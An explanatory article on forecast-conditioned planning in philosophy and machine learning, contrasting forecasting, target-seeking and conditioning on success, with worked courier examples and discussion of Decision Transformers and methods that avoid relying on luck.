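# Forecast-conditioned planning: acting to make a prediction come true

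## What is the difference between forecasting an outcome, aiming at it and planning for it?

Forecast-conditioned planning is a family of procedures in which an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) starts from a statement about the future and works out its actions from there. In ordinary planning, the agent instead predicts what each possible action would lead to and picks the one with the best results. Versions of forecast-conditioned planning appear in machine learning, neuroscience and the philosophy of action. Writers in all three fields tend to call the starting statement a "prediction", even though agents use it in some very different ways.

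The sentence "the parcel will arrive by noon" can express a forecast, a target or one consideration in a plan. A depot clerk who posts it on the tracking page is making a forecast. She has looked at the traffic and the courier's record, and she thinks noon is likely. If the courier's manager says it to the courier as an instruction, it becomes a target for the courier to meet. The courier can also treat arrival by noon as one consideration in a plan and weigh it against others, such as fuel and tolls. The clerk, the manager and the courier would each respond differently if the parcel looked likely to be late.

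### Direction of fit

The standard illustration comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. Suppose both include butter, but the man comes home with margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and changing his list would not correct it. The detective's mistake is in what he wrote, so he can correct it by changing his list.

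Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as Michael Thompson notes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe (1998). A mismatch between the world and a belief or record is a reason to change the belief or record, whereas a mismatch with an order, intention or desire is a reason to change the world. Anscombe adds that the shopper's list bears the same relation to the basket whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him. So the direction of fit is the same whether an agent chose its target or received it from someone else.

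Statements about the future need a little more care than the shopping case, because the detective writes after the purchase and a forecaster writes before the event. If the parcel is still in the van at one o'clock, the clerk's forecast and the courier's attempt to meet the target have both failed, and nobody can repair either. The difference between them shows up earlier. If both hear at eleven about an accident on the usual road, the clerk lowers her estimate, while the courier looks for another road.

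The grammar of a statement doesn't show which of these the speaker is doing. Anscombe defines "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future, then separates them by how a speaker would justify them. If asked why the parcel will arrive by noon, the clerk will cite evidence about traffic. If asked why she will be there by noon, the courier may say that the customer has a train to catch, which is a reason for acting but not evidence about traffic. One statement can also express both an intention and an estimate. In Lennertz's *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023), a person with a free Sunday learns that the eggs have run out and says "I will go to the store today", which expresses an intention to go and, it seems, a belief that the trip will happen.

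People confuse forecasting an outcome with aiming at it, and this usually makes the forecast less accurate. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* argues that someone who is trying hard for an outcome can easily avoid thinking about bad futures by rating them as improbable. A courier who puts her chances of arriving on time at 95% because she badly wants to be on time has based her forecast on her goal, and she will not be ready for the traffic jam that an honest estimate would have led her to expect.

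### Probability, policies and expected value

A probability is a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), often written as a percentage. A *conditional* probability, written $P(A \mid B)$ and read "the probability of A given B", is the probability of A once attention is restricted to the cases where B holds:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

If a courier has taken the motorway on 20 mornings and arrived by noon on 18 of them, we can estimate the probability that she arrives by noon, given that she takes the motorway, as 18/20, or 90%. This is different from the probability that she took the motorway, given that she arrived by noon. Similarly, nearly everyone who has won a marathon owns running shoes, but hardly anyone who owns running shoes has won a marathon.

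A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. *Subjective functions* (2025) writes this as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the usual notation in machine learning. A policy can be a strict rule, which gives one action probability 1, or a loose habit. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the records, or the default habits, from which the agent's probabilities come.

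A *world model* is the agent's account of how situations change, with or without its actions. For any situation and action, it gives the probability of each thing that might happen next. Only some machines have an explicit world model, meaning a separate component that their builders can identify. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model in some form. Their proof covers finite environments with fixed rules, where every situation can be reached from every other.

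*Expected value* combines probabilities with preferences. It is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A fair coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of 5, although no single toss pays 5.

### Three procedures

Write $s$ for the present situation, $a$ for an action and $G$ for the stated outcome, here "the parcel arrives by noon".

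**Ordinary planning** means predicting the results of each available action and choosing the action whose results have the highest expected value:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\, U(o)$$

The sum runs over everything $o$ that might result, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values it, drawbacks included. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, divides the work in this formula into two stages. One stage predicts what would follow from a candidate action, and the other ranks the candidates. The survey also says that a forecast must distinguish between the candidate actions to be useful for planning, which an ordinary forecast may well fail to do. The clerk's estimate on the tracking page can be perfectly accurate and still not help in choosing a route, because it is a single number for the whole morning,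 whichever route the van takes.

**Target-seeking** means choosing the action that makes the stated outcome most probable, whatever else the action does:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } P(G \mid s, a)$$

Target-seeking is a special case of ordinary planning in which the planner cares only whether $G$ happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines $U$ as 1 when $G$ happens and 0 when it does not, so the expected value of an action is the probability of $G$ given that action.

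A recent machine example is the planner in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026). For each possible action, it predicts the next observation and estimates the probability of then reaching the goal over several time spans. It ranks the actions accordingly. After each move, it checks where it ended up and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The ranking includes no penalty for the moves themselves.

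**Conditioning on an outcome** means treating the outcome as if the agent had already observed it, and acting as the resulting probabilities say the agent would have acted:

$$\pi_G(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, G)$$

The probabilities on the right come from the behaviour policy and how the world responds to it. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up the procedure as "act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded". In practice, a learning system collects many attempts, keeps the ones that ended well and imitates the actions in them. The result is a policy that assigns a probability to every action, whereas the other two procedures each produce a best action.

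In the formulas, $G$ is to the left of the bar in target-seeking and to the right of it in conditioning. The example of the marathon runners' shoes shows that swapping the two sides can change the answer completely. The difference is hard to hear in everyday English, where "do what goes with success" (conditioning) and "do what leads to success" (target-seeking) sound like the same advice.

Several systems and theories derive actions from a predicted future by conditioning or a closely related method. Russo's examples from machine learning include the common practice of further training a language model on its own high-scoring answers, and Decision Transformers, which generate actions on the condition that the total reward will be high. Active inference, a theory of the brain that engineers have also turned into algorithms, treats decision-making as a kind of inference. In *What Type of Inference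 is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) start with a model that predicts future observations and the consequences of actions. They then add the agent's goals to the model as further probabilities, which are high for the states and observations the agent wants.

Some philosophers go further and identify intention with a kind of belief. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is just to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. The essay *A case for LLMs as self predictors* applies a similar idea to language models. It defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them, such as "I grab that glass of water". If any of these views is right, the clerk's sentence and the courier's differ less than the shopping list example suggests.

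### The courier's choice

A small example shows how the procedures differ. A courier can take two routes to a customer, one of which is a toll motorway. Arriving by noon is worth 10 units to her, arriving late is worth nothing, and the toll costs 5 units.

| Route | How often she takes it, by habit | Chance of arriving by noon | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 50% | none |
| Motorway | 20% | 90% | 5 |

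Assume that the chances of arriving hold however she comes to pick the route. (They might not. If she had only ever used the motorway on quiet days, her record would flatter it.)

The clerk wants a forecast, so she has to allow for both routes. The road contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the motorway 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the parcel has a 58% chance of arriving by noon. If she puts 58% on the tracking page every morning and the parcel is on time on about 58 mornings in 100, she has done her job, whether or not she wants the parcel to arrive.

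The courier who plans in the ordinary way works out an expected value for each route:

- Road: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Motorway: 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4

She takes the road. The motorway would raise her chance of being on time by 40 percentage points, but at these values that improvement is worth only 4, which is less than the toll of 5.

The courier who treats "the parcel will arrive by noon" as her target takes the motorway because it gives her a 90% chance of success instead of 50%. She ignores the toll, so she would pay 5,000 as readily as 5, and would still pay if the motorway's advantage shrank to one percentage point.

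The target-seeker's choice is wrong if 10 and 5 are the right values, but they may not be. If the parcel holds medicine that someone needs by noon, 10 is far too low, and once arrival is worth more than 12.5, the ordinary planner takes the motorway too. Ordinary planning depends on the accuracy of both its values and its world model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail or make things worse.

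A goal might also be represented without values like 10 and 5. Richard Ngo argues in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that functions which score every possible state of the world tend to be built from fairly simple features, and that many serious goals do not reduce to such features. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a sense of how all its parts should fit together, but may not know how to score a cathedral that falls somewhat short, or how to trade a chance of one design against a chance of another. Ngo suggests thinking of such a goal as the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and grants that steering towards an ideal makes most sense for an agent already close to it. A high-school student who hopes to run a major company has to start by choosing between plans based on how likely each is to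 succeed, which is target-seeking.

Neither of the courier's decisions depended on her habits. If she had taken the motorway on 2% of mornings, or on 70%, the clerk's forecast would have changed, but the expected values would still be 5 and 4 and the chances of arriving would still be 50% and 90%. Her habits would matter if she chose by conditioning on arriving by noon, because $P(a \mid s, G)$ depends on how often she usually takes each route.

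## What does an agent do if it acts as though the outcome had already happened?

An agent that acts as though an outcome had already happened mostly keeps to its usual behaviour, but it chooses more often the actions that have more often been followed by that outcome. Suppose the courier keeps a log of 100 mornings that match her habits exactly. She took the road on 80 mornings and arrived by noon on 40 of those. She took the motorway on the other 20 and arrived by noon on 18 of those. To condition on arriving by noon, she crosses out the 42 late mornings, which leaves 58. She took the motorway on 18 of the 58, or 31%, so tomorrow she takes it with probability 31%, up from her usual 20%.

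Conditioning on arriving by noon raises the courier's chance of doing so from 58% to 62.4%. Target-seeking would raise it to 90%, because she would take the motorway every time. When she conditions, she still takes the road on more than two mornings in three. She usually takes the road, and half of those trips arrive on time, so most of her on-time arrivals are by road.

### Bayes' rule

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which turns "how probable is success, given this action?" into "how probable is this action, given success?". Write $\pi_0$ for the behaviour policy. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ and succeeds is $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(G \mid s, a)$. Dividing by the overall probability of success gives the new policy:

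$$\pi_G(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

The new probability of an action is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the overall success rate. For the motorway, that is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.58, or 31%. If a task takes several actions, an action's success rate is the chance that the agent succeeds if it takes that action now and follows its old habits afterwards. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues derived the same formula in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), before Russo did.

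The success rates affect the result only through their ratio. If the road got the courier there on 5% of mornings and the motorway on 9%, conditioning would still move her to 31% motorway. An action that the agent never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. If the courier has never tried the back lanes, she still won't take them after conditioning.

Sometimes a single round of conditioning gives the same answer as target-seeking. For example, if someone picks at random from 100 similar keys and only one opens the door, every recorded success involves that key. Conditioning on the door opening therefore raises the probability of picking it from 1% to 100% in one round.

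Russo gives an example at the other extreme. A gambler chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. She has been playing each half the time, so she wins 50% of her games. Of her wins, 50.5% came from the better machine, so if she conditions on winning, she plays it 50.5% of the time. Her success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Always playing the better machine would raise it to 50.5%, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap.

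### How far one round goes

The keys and the slot machines differ in how much the choice of action affects the result. Russo measures this with a quantity called *action-influence*. Take the success rates of the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, and divide their standard deviation (a measure of spread) by their mean. Action-influence is the square of that ratio:

$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } P(G \mid s,a)}{\text{mean of } P(G \mid s,a)}\right)^2$$

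It is zero if every action succeeds equally often or if the agent always does the same thing. It is 0.0001 for the slot machines and 99 for the keys.

The other quantity in Russo's analysis is the *chi-squared distance* between the new policy and the old one. It takes the change in each action's probability, squares it, divides it by the old probability and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

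Russo proves that three numbers are exactly equal in every situation: the relative improvement from conditioning, the chi-squared distance that the policy moves, and the action-influence. For the courier, all three are about 7.6%:

- Relative improvement: (0.624 − 0.58) / 0.58 = 0.076
- Policy change: 0.1103² / 0.2 + 0.1103² / 0.8 = 0.076
- Action-influence: (0.16 / 0.58)² = 0.076

In a task with several decisions, "relative improvement" here means the gain from changing one decision and then making the later ones as before. Changing all the decisions gains at least as much as changing one, so exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success.

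Russo's main theorem is that conditioning exactly solves an optimisation problem, even though it involves no explicit search for a better policy. Of all the policies within a certain chi-squared distance of the behaviour policy, conditioning gives the one with the largest first-order improvement. A first-order calculation scores new actions in the situations the old policy would have reached, without accounting for any new situations those actions may lead to. The distance limit is the action-influence. With several situations, both the distance and the limit are totals over the situations that come up in successful attempts.

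The courier makes only one decision, so the theorem is easy to check. If she takes the motorway with probability $m$, her chi-squared distance from habit is $(m - 0.2)^2 / 0.16$. A limit of 0.076 lets $m$ go up to 0.31. Her chance of being on time rises with $m$, so the best policy within the limit is to take the motorway 31% of the time. She got the same policy by crossing out her late mornings.

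Methods for this kind of problem are called trust-region methods, because their estimates are trusted only near the old policy. Usually an engineer decides how far the policy may move. In conditioning, the limit follows from the records, and I see no general reason to think it is the right one. The theorem shows that conditioning is cautious, but some of that caution is pointless. The gambler would have to move a distance of 1 to play the better machine every time, and her limit is 0.0001, though nothing about slot machines makes the longer move dangerous.

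Conditioning is cautious, but that makes its failures easy to spot. When it achieves little, the policy has hardly changed, and a developer can measure this by comparing the old and new policies on recorded successful attempts, without running new ones.

Chi-squared distance heavily penalizes making rarely tried actions more likely, because it divides each squared change in probability by the action's old probability. Russo compares it with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of the distance between policies. Suppose the old policy takes some action with a small probability $\delta$. For a fixed distance between the policies, the highest probability that a new policy can give that action is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ under chi-squared and to $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL. If $\delta$ is one in a million, and we ignore the constants, the limit is 0.1% under chi-squared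 and about 7% under KL. Chi-squared puts a much smaller penalty on dropping actions that the old policy used to take than on making rare actions common.

The result about rare actions assumes a fixed limit, but in conditioning the limit grows with action-influence, which is why the right key's probability could rise from 1% to 100%. Rare actions gain little when the common ones also work fairly often. For example, if the courier took the motorway on only 2% of mornings, conditioning on arriving by noon would raise that to 3.5%.

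### Repeating the step

The courier can treat her new habits as the behaviour policy and condition on success again. Her overall success rate is now 0.624, so the motorway's share rises from 31% to 0.31 × 0.9 / 0.624, or 45%. Each round multiplies the odds that she takes the motorway rather than the road by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

| Rounds of conditioning | Motorway share | Chance of arriving by noon |
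|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 31% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 67.9% |
| 3 | 59% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 99% | 89.6% |

After ten rounds she is almost a target-seeker. The gambler also comes close to being one, but her odds of playing the better machine grow by only 2% a round, so she needs about 230 rounds before she plays it 99% of the time.

Russo left open whether repeated conditioning always ends at the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, for a broad class of problems, it ends at the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. They also point out that much of the answer was already known under another name. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had proved convergence for an equivalent update, assuming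 that every action starts with a positive probability.

Brun and Sun add a calculation of how many rounds are enough. For a single decision, halving the permitted shortfall from the best success rate adds a fixed number of rounds, which is larger when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on how close the two actions are. Under that limit, halving the shortfall at most doubles the number of rounds guaranteed to be enough. By their formula, 11 rounds are enough to bring the courier within one percentage point of 90%, though she actually needs only nine. For long sequences of decisions in which later rewards count for less, their guarantee is weaker, and the number of rounds can grow much faster.

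These proofs assume that the agent knows its success rates exactly. An agent working from a short log may stop taking a good action by chance. If the courier conditions on just ten mornings, there is about a 14% chance that none of them was an on-time motorway trip. Her motorway share would then drop to zero and stay there, because she cannot record a success on a road she no longer takes. Russo raises a similar worry, that progress could stall because conditioning does not force the agent to explore.

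If an agent faces a single decision and knows the success rates, it can get the effect of several rounds at once by raising each success rate to a power. Squaring 0.5 and 0.9 before reweighting the courier's original habits gives a 45% chance of taking the motorway, the same as after two rounds. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds an adjustable power of this kind into policies that generate actions with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Increasing the power improved performance up to a point, then made the policies worse. In some goal-reaching tasks, the method doubled the success rate of plain conditioning.

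In longer tasks the agent usually needs to make fresh attempts, because an action's success rate depends on what the agent does next, and that changes every round. Fresh attempts also contain more successes to learn from. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes this point about a closely related method, in which repetition changes the source of the next batch of data and further training on the stored data cannot. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, had already alternated between training a policy to produce actions for a requested reward and using it to collect more data. Some versions worked well but still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time.

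### From imitating successes to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems improve by trial and error, includes many methods that look nothing like conditioning. A *policy-gradient* method calculates which small change to the policy would raise the chance of success fastest, makes that change, collects new attempts and repeats. The classic example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

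Russo shows that REINFORCE is conditioning with the behaviour policy updated after every small step. The courier can adjust only her motorway share $m$. Her chance of arriving by noon is $0.5 + 0.4m$, which has a slope of 0.4 everywhere, so REINFORCE follows the gradient by increasing $m$.

Now suppose that she instead learns to imitate her 58 successful mornings, a little at a time. The standard score for imitation is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions, here $0.31 \log m + 0.69 \log(1 - m)$. At her starting point of $m = 0.2$, the slope of this score is 0.31/0.2 − 0.69/0.8, or about 0.69. That is the same as 0.4/0.58, the slope of her success rate divided by the success rate itself. Russo proves that this holds in general:

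$$\text{gradient of the imitation score} = \frac{\text{gradient of the success rate}}{\text{success rate}}$$

A gradient is a slope in many dimensions, used when a policy has many adjustable parts. The equation holds when the records come from the current policy. Imitating successes then changes the policy in the same direction as directly increasing the success rate would, and only the size of the step differs.

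Conditioning and optimising diverge after the first step. If the courier goes on imitating the same 58 mornings, the slope shrinks as she approaches 31% and is zero when she gets there. If she instead starts a new log after each small adjustment, the slope stays above zero until she takes the motorway every day. The difference between conditioning and optimising therefore depends partly on how often the agent replaces its records.

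A proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, helps explain why old records eventually stop helping. Imitating successes maximises a lower bound on the success rate, a figure the true rate cannot fall below. The bound equals the true rate when the new policy is the same as the old one, and becomes less informative as the two diverge. If the courier takes the motorway 31% of the time, the bound peaks at 60.0%, while her true rate is 62.4%. If she always takes the motorway, her true rate is 90%, but the bound is minus infinity, because a policy that never takes the road gives zero probability to 40 of the mornings it should imitate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also notes that training on successes alone keeps a policy near the old one and limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

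When an agent learns many tasks at once, dividing by the success rate also gives more weight to the hard ones. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study language models learning to answer a set of questions. REINFORCE does gradient ascent on the average probability of a correct answer, while training on correct answers, with fresh samples each time, does gradient ascent on the average *logarithm* of that probability. For a single question the two objectives are equivalent, since whatever raises a number also raises its logarithm. Over many questions they differ, because with the logarithm a given small gain in probability counts 50 times as much on a question the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

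Researchers disagree about whether to maximize the probability of a correct answer or its logarithm. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm and expect the best choice to vary by task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the logarithm is the principled objective. Its method averages over successful attempts, whereas REINFORCE averages over all attempts, and it outperformed standard methods on every model and task tested. Both sides want to raise the probability of a correct answer on each question, so the dispute is about how to divide effort among questions.

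Experiments comparing repeated imitation with policy gradients have had mixed results. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small language model on counting problems. Before training, the model got 67.3% of test problems right. One round of imitating its own correct answers left it at 66.9%, and three rounds with fresh samples brought it to 70.1%. GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, reached 77.8%. Three rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rest is due to repetition, because GRPO both refreshed its samples 300 times and learned from wrong answers.

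*HexIt* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a system that learns to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks. The policy improved when it repeatedly imitated its own accepted attempts, but every policy-gradient update in the comparison made it worse. Even the versions that a safeguard stopped after 20 of 1,000 planned training steps lost between a third and more than half of their successes by the third round. The test was small, but it shows that a cautious method can perform better when larger updates are unstable.

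### When the guarantee holds

Russo's guarantee concerns only the chance of success, so its value depends on how success is defined. Success here means arriving by noon, but the courier also cares about the toll. She values the road at 5 and the motorway at 4, so her habits are worth 4.80 a morning on average. Conditioning on arriving by noon makes her more punctual but lowers that average to 4.69, and repeating it moves the average towards 4.

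Russo describes a way to bring everything that matters into the definition. Score each attempt from 0 to 1 according to its total value, then label it a success with a probability equal to its score. Suppose the courier gives 1 to arriving on time without paying a toll, 0 to paying the toll and arriving late anyway, and scores in proportion to everything between. The road then "succeeds" 67% of the time and the motorway 60%, and conditioning lowers her motorway share from 20% to 18%. If she keeps repeating it, she ends up always taking the road, as the ordinary planner did. (A more common shortcut is to count any attempt that scores above some threshold as a success, but this can favour risky actions that occasionally get lucky.)

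The guarantee also requires the recorded situation to include whatever the behaviour policy was responding to. Suppose the courier's manager tells her to be quick on half of mornings and to save money on the other half. When told to be quick, she takes the motorway 80% of the time and arrives by noon on 82% of mornings. When told to save money, she always takes the road. If her log leaves out the instructions, it shows only that she takes the motorway 40% of the time. A policy that conditions this log on arriving by noon would take the motorway 55% of the time and arrive by noon on 72% of mornings. This is better than her average across the two instructions, but worse than the 82% she already achieved when told to be quick.

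Eysenbach and colleagues identified this problem in systems that learn many goals from one pool of records. Such systems first average the policies for different goals and then reweight the average by success, and the averaging can lower performance by more than the reweighting raises it. In their example with two goals, the final policies did about 13% worse than the ones that produced the data, and they prove that in some cases every repetition of the procedure makes the policies worse. Russo's formulation avoids this by letting the "situation" include the whole history, which for the courier would include the instruction. Conditioning only on the mornings when she was told to be quick would raise her motorway share from 80% to 88%.

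A similar difficulty arises even with a single goal if her choices depended on something that wasn't recorded, for instance if she chose the motorway only when she could see that traffic was light. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the assumption that rules this out "no unobserved confounding", and shows that when it holds, an agent that copies recorded actions performs as well as whoever took them.

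## Why does conditioning on a good outcome make an agent count on luck?

Suppose someone can take 5 for certain or enter a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. So far she has chosen each option half the time. Now she chooses by conditioning on "I receive 10". Only the lottery pays 10, so she always enters it. She now averages 1 a round, compared with 3 before and 5 if she always took the certain payment.

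This is consistent with the guarantee that conditioning never lowers the chance of success, since her chance of receiving 10 has doubled from 5% to 10%. But that chance is a poor measure of how well she is doing. A target-seeker told to get 10 would also enter the lottery, but would expect to lose nine times in ten. Someone who conditions on receiving 10 makes the further mistake of treating the win as already observed, so she expects the lottery to pay every time.

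### Copying the actions without the luck

Observing an outcome tells an agent about everything that led to it, including events it had no control over. Write $c$ for a chance event, such as the lottery draw. Conditioning on $G$ then changes two sets of probabilities at once:

$$P(a, c \mid G) = P(a \mid G) \times P(c \mid a, G)$$

The agent can act on the first factor by choosing its actions with those probabilities. It can't control the second, because $c$ still follows $P(c \mid a)$. In the lottery, the probability of winning is 1 given that she enters and receives 10, but 0.1 given only that she enters.

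In a longer task, the same gap can occur at every step, so a record of successes may reflect good luck at many steps. Russo distinguishes the situations that arise in successful attempts from those that arise when an agent imitates such attempts, and writes that imitation "cannot re-create the luck".

### Decision Transformers

A popular family of machine-learning systems uses this kind of conditioning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network of the type used in language models on records of past attempts. They represented each step of an attempt by the reward still to come (the *return-to-go*), the situation and the action, in that order. The network learned to predict each action from what came before it. To use the network, an operator enters a high return as though it were a fact about the attempt now starting. The network produces an action, the program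 subtracts the reward received from the return-to-go, and the cycle repeats.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with random walks on a graph. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the walker reaches the goal. When they asked a network trained only on random walks for the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. They write in their abstract that the system, unlike most earlier methods, "simply outputs the optimal actions" without estimating the value of situations.

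Chen and colleagues report that in early tests using records of simulated robots walking and running, their method scored 74.7 on average. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong method that, unlike theirs, estimates values, scored 63.9, and imitating every recorded attempt scored 46.4. On four Atari games, their method was competitive with CQL on three and far behind on the fourth. They also found that imitating only the best recorded attempts often worked about as well as their method, which suggests that asking for a high return has much the same effect as removing the poor attempts from the records.

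Almost all of these tests involved little chance. In a world without chance, an action sequence that once earned a high return will earn it again. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a similar method called Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning in 2019, had already acknowledged that random environments needed a different approach, such as working with expected returns. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) write that people used the simple version in random environments anyway, partly because many of them are only slightly random.

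According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proved by 2022 that return conditioning finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the records cover expert behaviour and each return points to a single best action. Methods that estimate values work under weaker conditions. They can also combine the good half of one recorded attempt with the good half of another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that return conditioning may struggle to do this if the combined path never appeared in the records.

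### The gambling environment

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) presents a small test in which return conditioning fails no matter how much data it has. An agent chooses once among three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with average rewards of −2.5 and −5. The agent that produced the training data chose each action a third of the time.

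An agent conditioned on receiving exactly 1 ought to take the sure action. But the milder gamble also pays 1 on half of its plays (its losses come on the other half), so it accounts for a third of the recorded attempts that ended with 1. The agent therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = -0.17$$

More data only makes the estimate of "a third" more precise. The gamble never loses in the records of successes, so gambling looks safe there, and no policy could produce those records in the real environment.

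The shortfall has two causes. The first is that a single round of conditioning on receiving 1 raises the chance of receiving it only from 50% to 83%, though repeated rounds would raise it towards 100%. The second is that the condition ignores the size of the losses. When the agent gambles and doesn't receive 1, it loses about 6, but conditioning only on whether it received 1 treats that loss the same as any other miss.

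Connect Four shows the problem in a more natural setting. Paster and colleagues used an opponent that plays perfectly except that it fails to block in the rightmost column one time in five. An agent that moves first can always win by playing well. It can also stack pieces in that column and rely on the opponent failing to block. Half of the training data came from a player that did this, and its wins count the same as wins by skill.

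### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when imitation can reliably reproduce an outcome. An agent that has learned the right probabilities, and remembers what has happened so far, achieves $G$ every time if and only if

$$P(\text{next situation} \mid \text{history}) = P(\text{next situation} \mid \text{history}, G)$$

Once you know what the agent has done and seen, including the action it just took, learning that the attempt will succeed must give you no further information about how chance events turn out. "I receive 10" fails this test because it reveals the lottery draw, while "I take the option that averages 5" passes.

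Their fix, called ESPER, replaces the first kind of statement with the second. It sorts the recorded attempts into groups, and trains the sorting so that an attempt's group does not help a second network predict what the environment will do next. It then labels every attempt with the *average* return of its group and trains a Decision Transformer on those labels. In the gambling environment, a group can consist of all the attempts that took the same action. Every play of the milder gamble, including the lucky ones, then has the label −2.5, and an agent asked for a return of 1 takes only the sure action.

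The table gives each method's best average result. The highest possible score is 1 on all three tasks. The third task is a short version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues also trained ordinary return conditioning on different amounts of data. Its performance was the same with 5% of the five million recorded steps as with all of them.

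ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment behaves, and the way it forms groups can be unstable. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) also object that ESPER does not deal with randomness in the rewards themselves, and that it can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. In their example, which resembles the lottery, one action has a 1% chance of leading to 100 and another gives 10 for certain. An agent conditioned on 100 takes the first action and averages 1.

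*Dichotomy of Control* attaches a learned label to each recorded attempt and trains the policy to imitate the actions that go with each label. The label must carry no information about any reward or next situation beyond what the history and the action already provide, so it can describe what the agent will do but not whether it will be lucky. To act, the system samples many labels, estimates the average return of each and uses the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's actual average return under a label matches the predicted one, assuming that the data match the environment and training succeeds perfectly.

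In one test, Yang and colleagues used two slot machines, and the recorded player rarely chose the better one. Suppose the better machine pays 90% of the time but got only 10% of the recorded plays, while the other pays 10% of the time and got the remaining 90%. Each machine then produced the same number of wins, so an agent conditioned on winning plays them equally often and wins half the time. Their method came close to the best possible rate, here 90%, in every version of the problem they tried. In a grid world with slippery ice, the method matched the Decision Transformer when the records came from a fairly good player and did better when they came from a poor one. The method still cannot combine parts of different attempts well.

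An agent trained to allow for a strong opponent can still count on lucky results from its own moves. In games, a high return in the records may only mean that the opponent played badly. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (2024) corrects for this by conditioning on the return an agent would get against the best possible opponent, but it treats the results of moves as certain. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give a game in which a player can take a sure 8 or make a risky move. The opponent's best reply to the risky move leads to a position worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 15 with probability 0.1. The risky move is therefore worth 6 on average, but the rare 15 can make the earlier system overrate it. Tang and colleagues condition on expected values instead, and got the best worst-case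 results on average across five small artificial games.

These repairs bring back expected values. ESPER averages returns within a group, Yang and colleagues estimate an average return for each label, and Tang and colleagues learn the value of each position with a standard reinforcement learning technique. Return conditioning was attractive largely because it seemed to make such estimates unnecessary. A repaired agent still treats a statement about its future as given, but the statement now comes from something close to ordinary planning.

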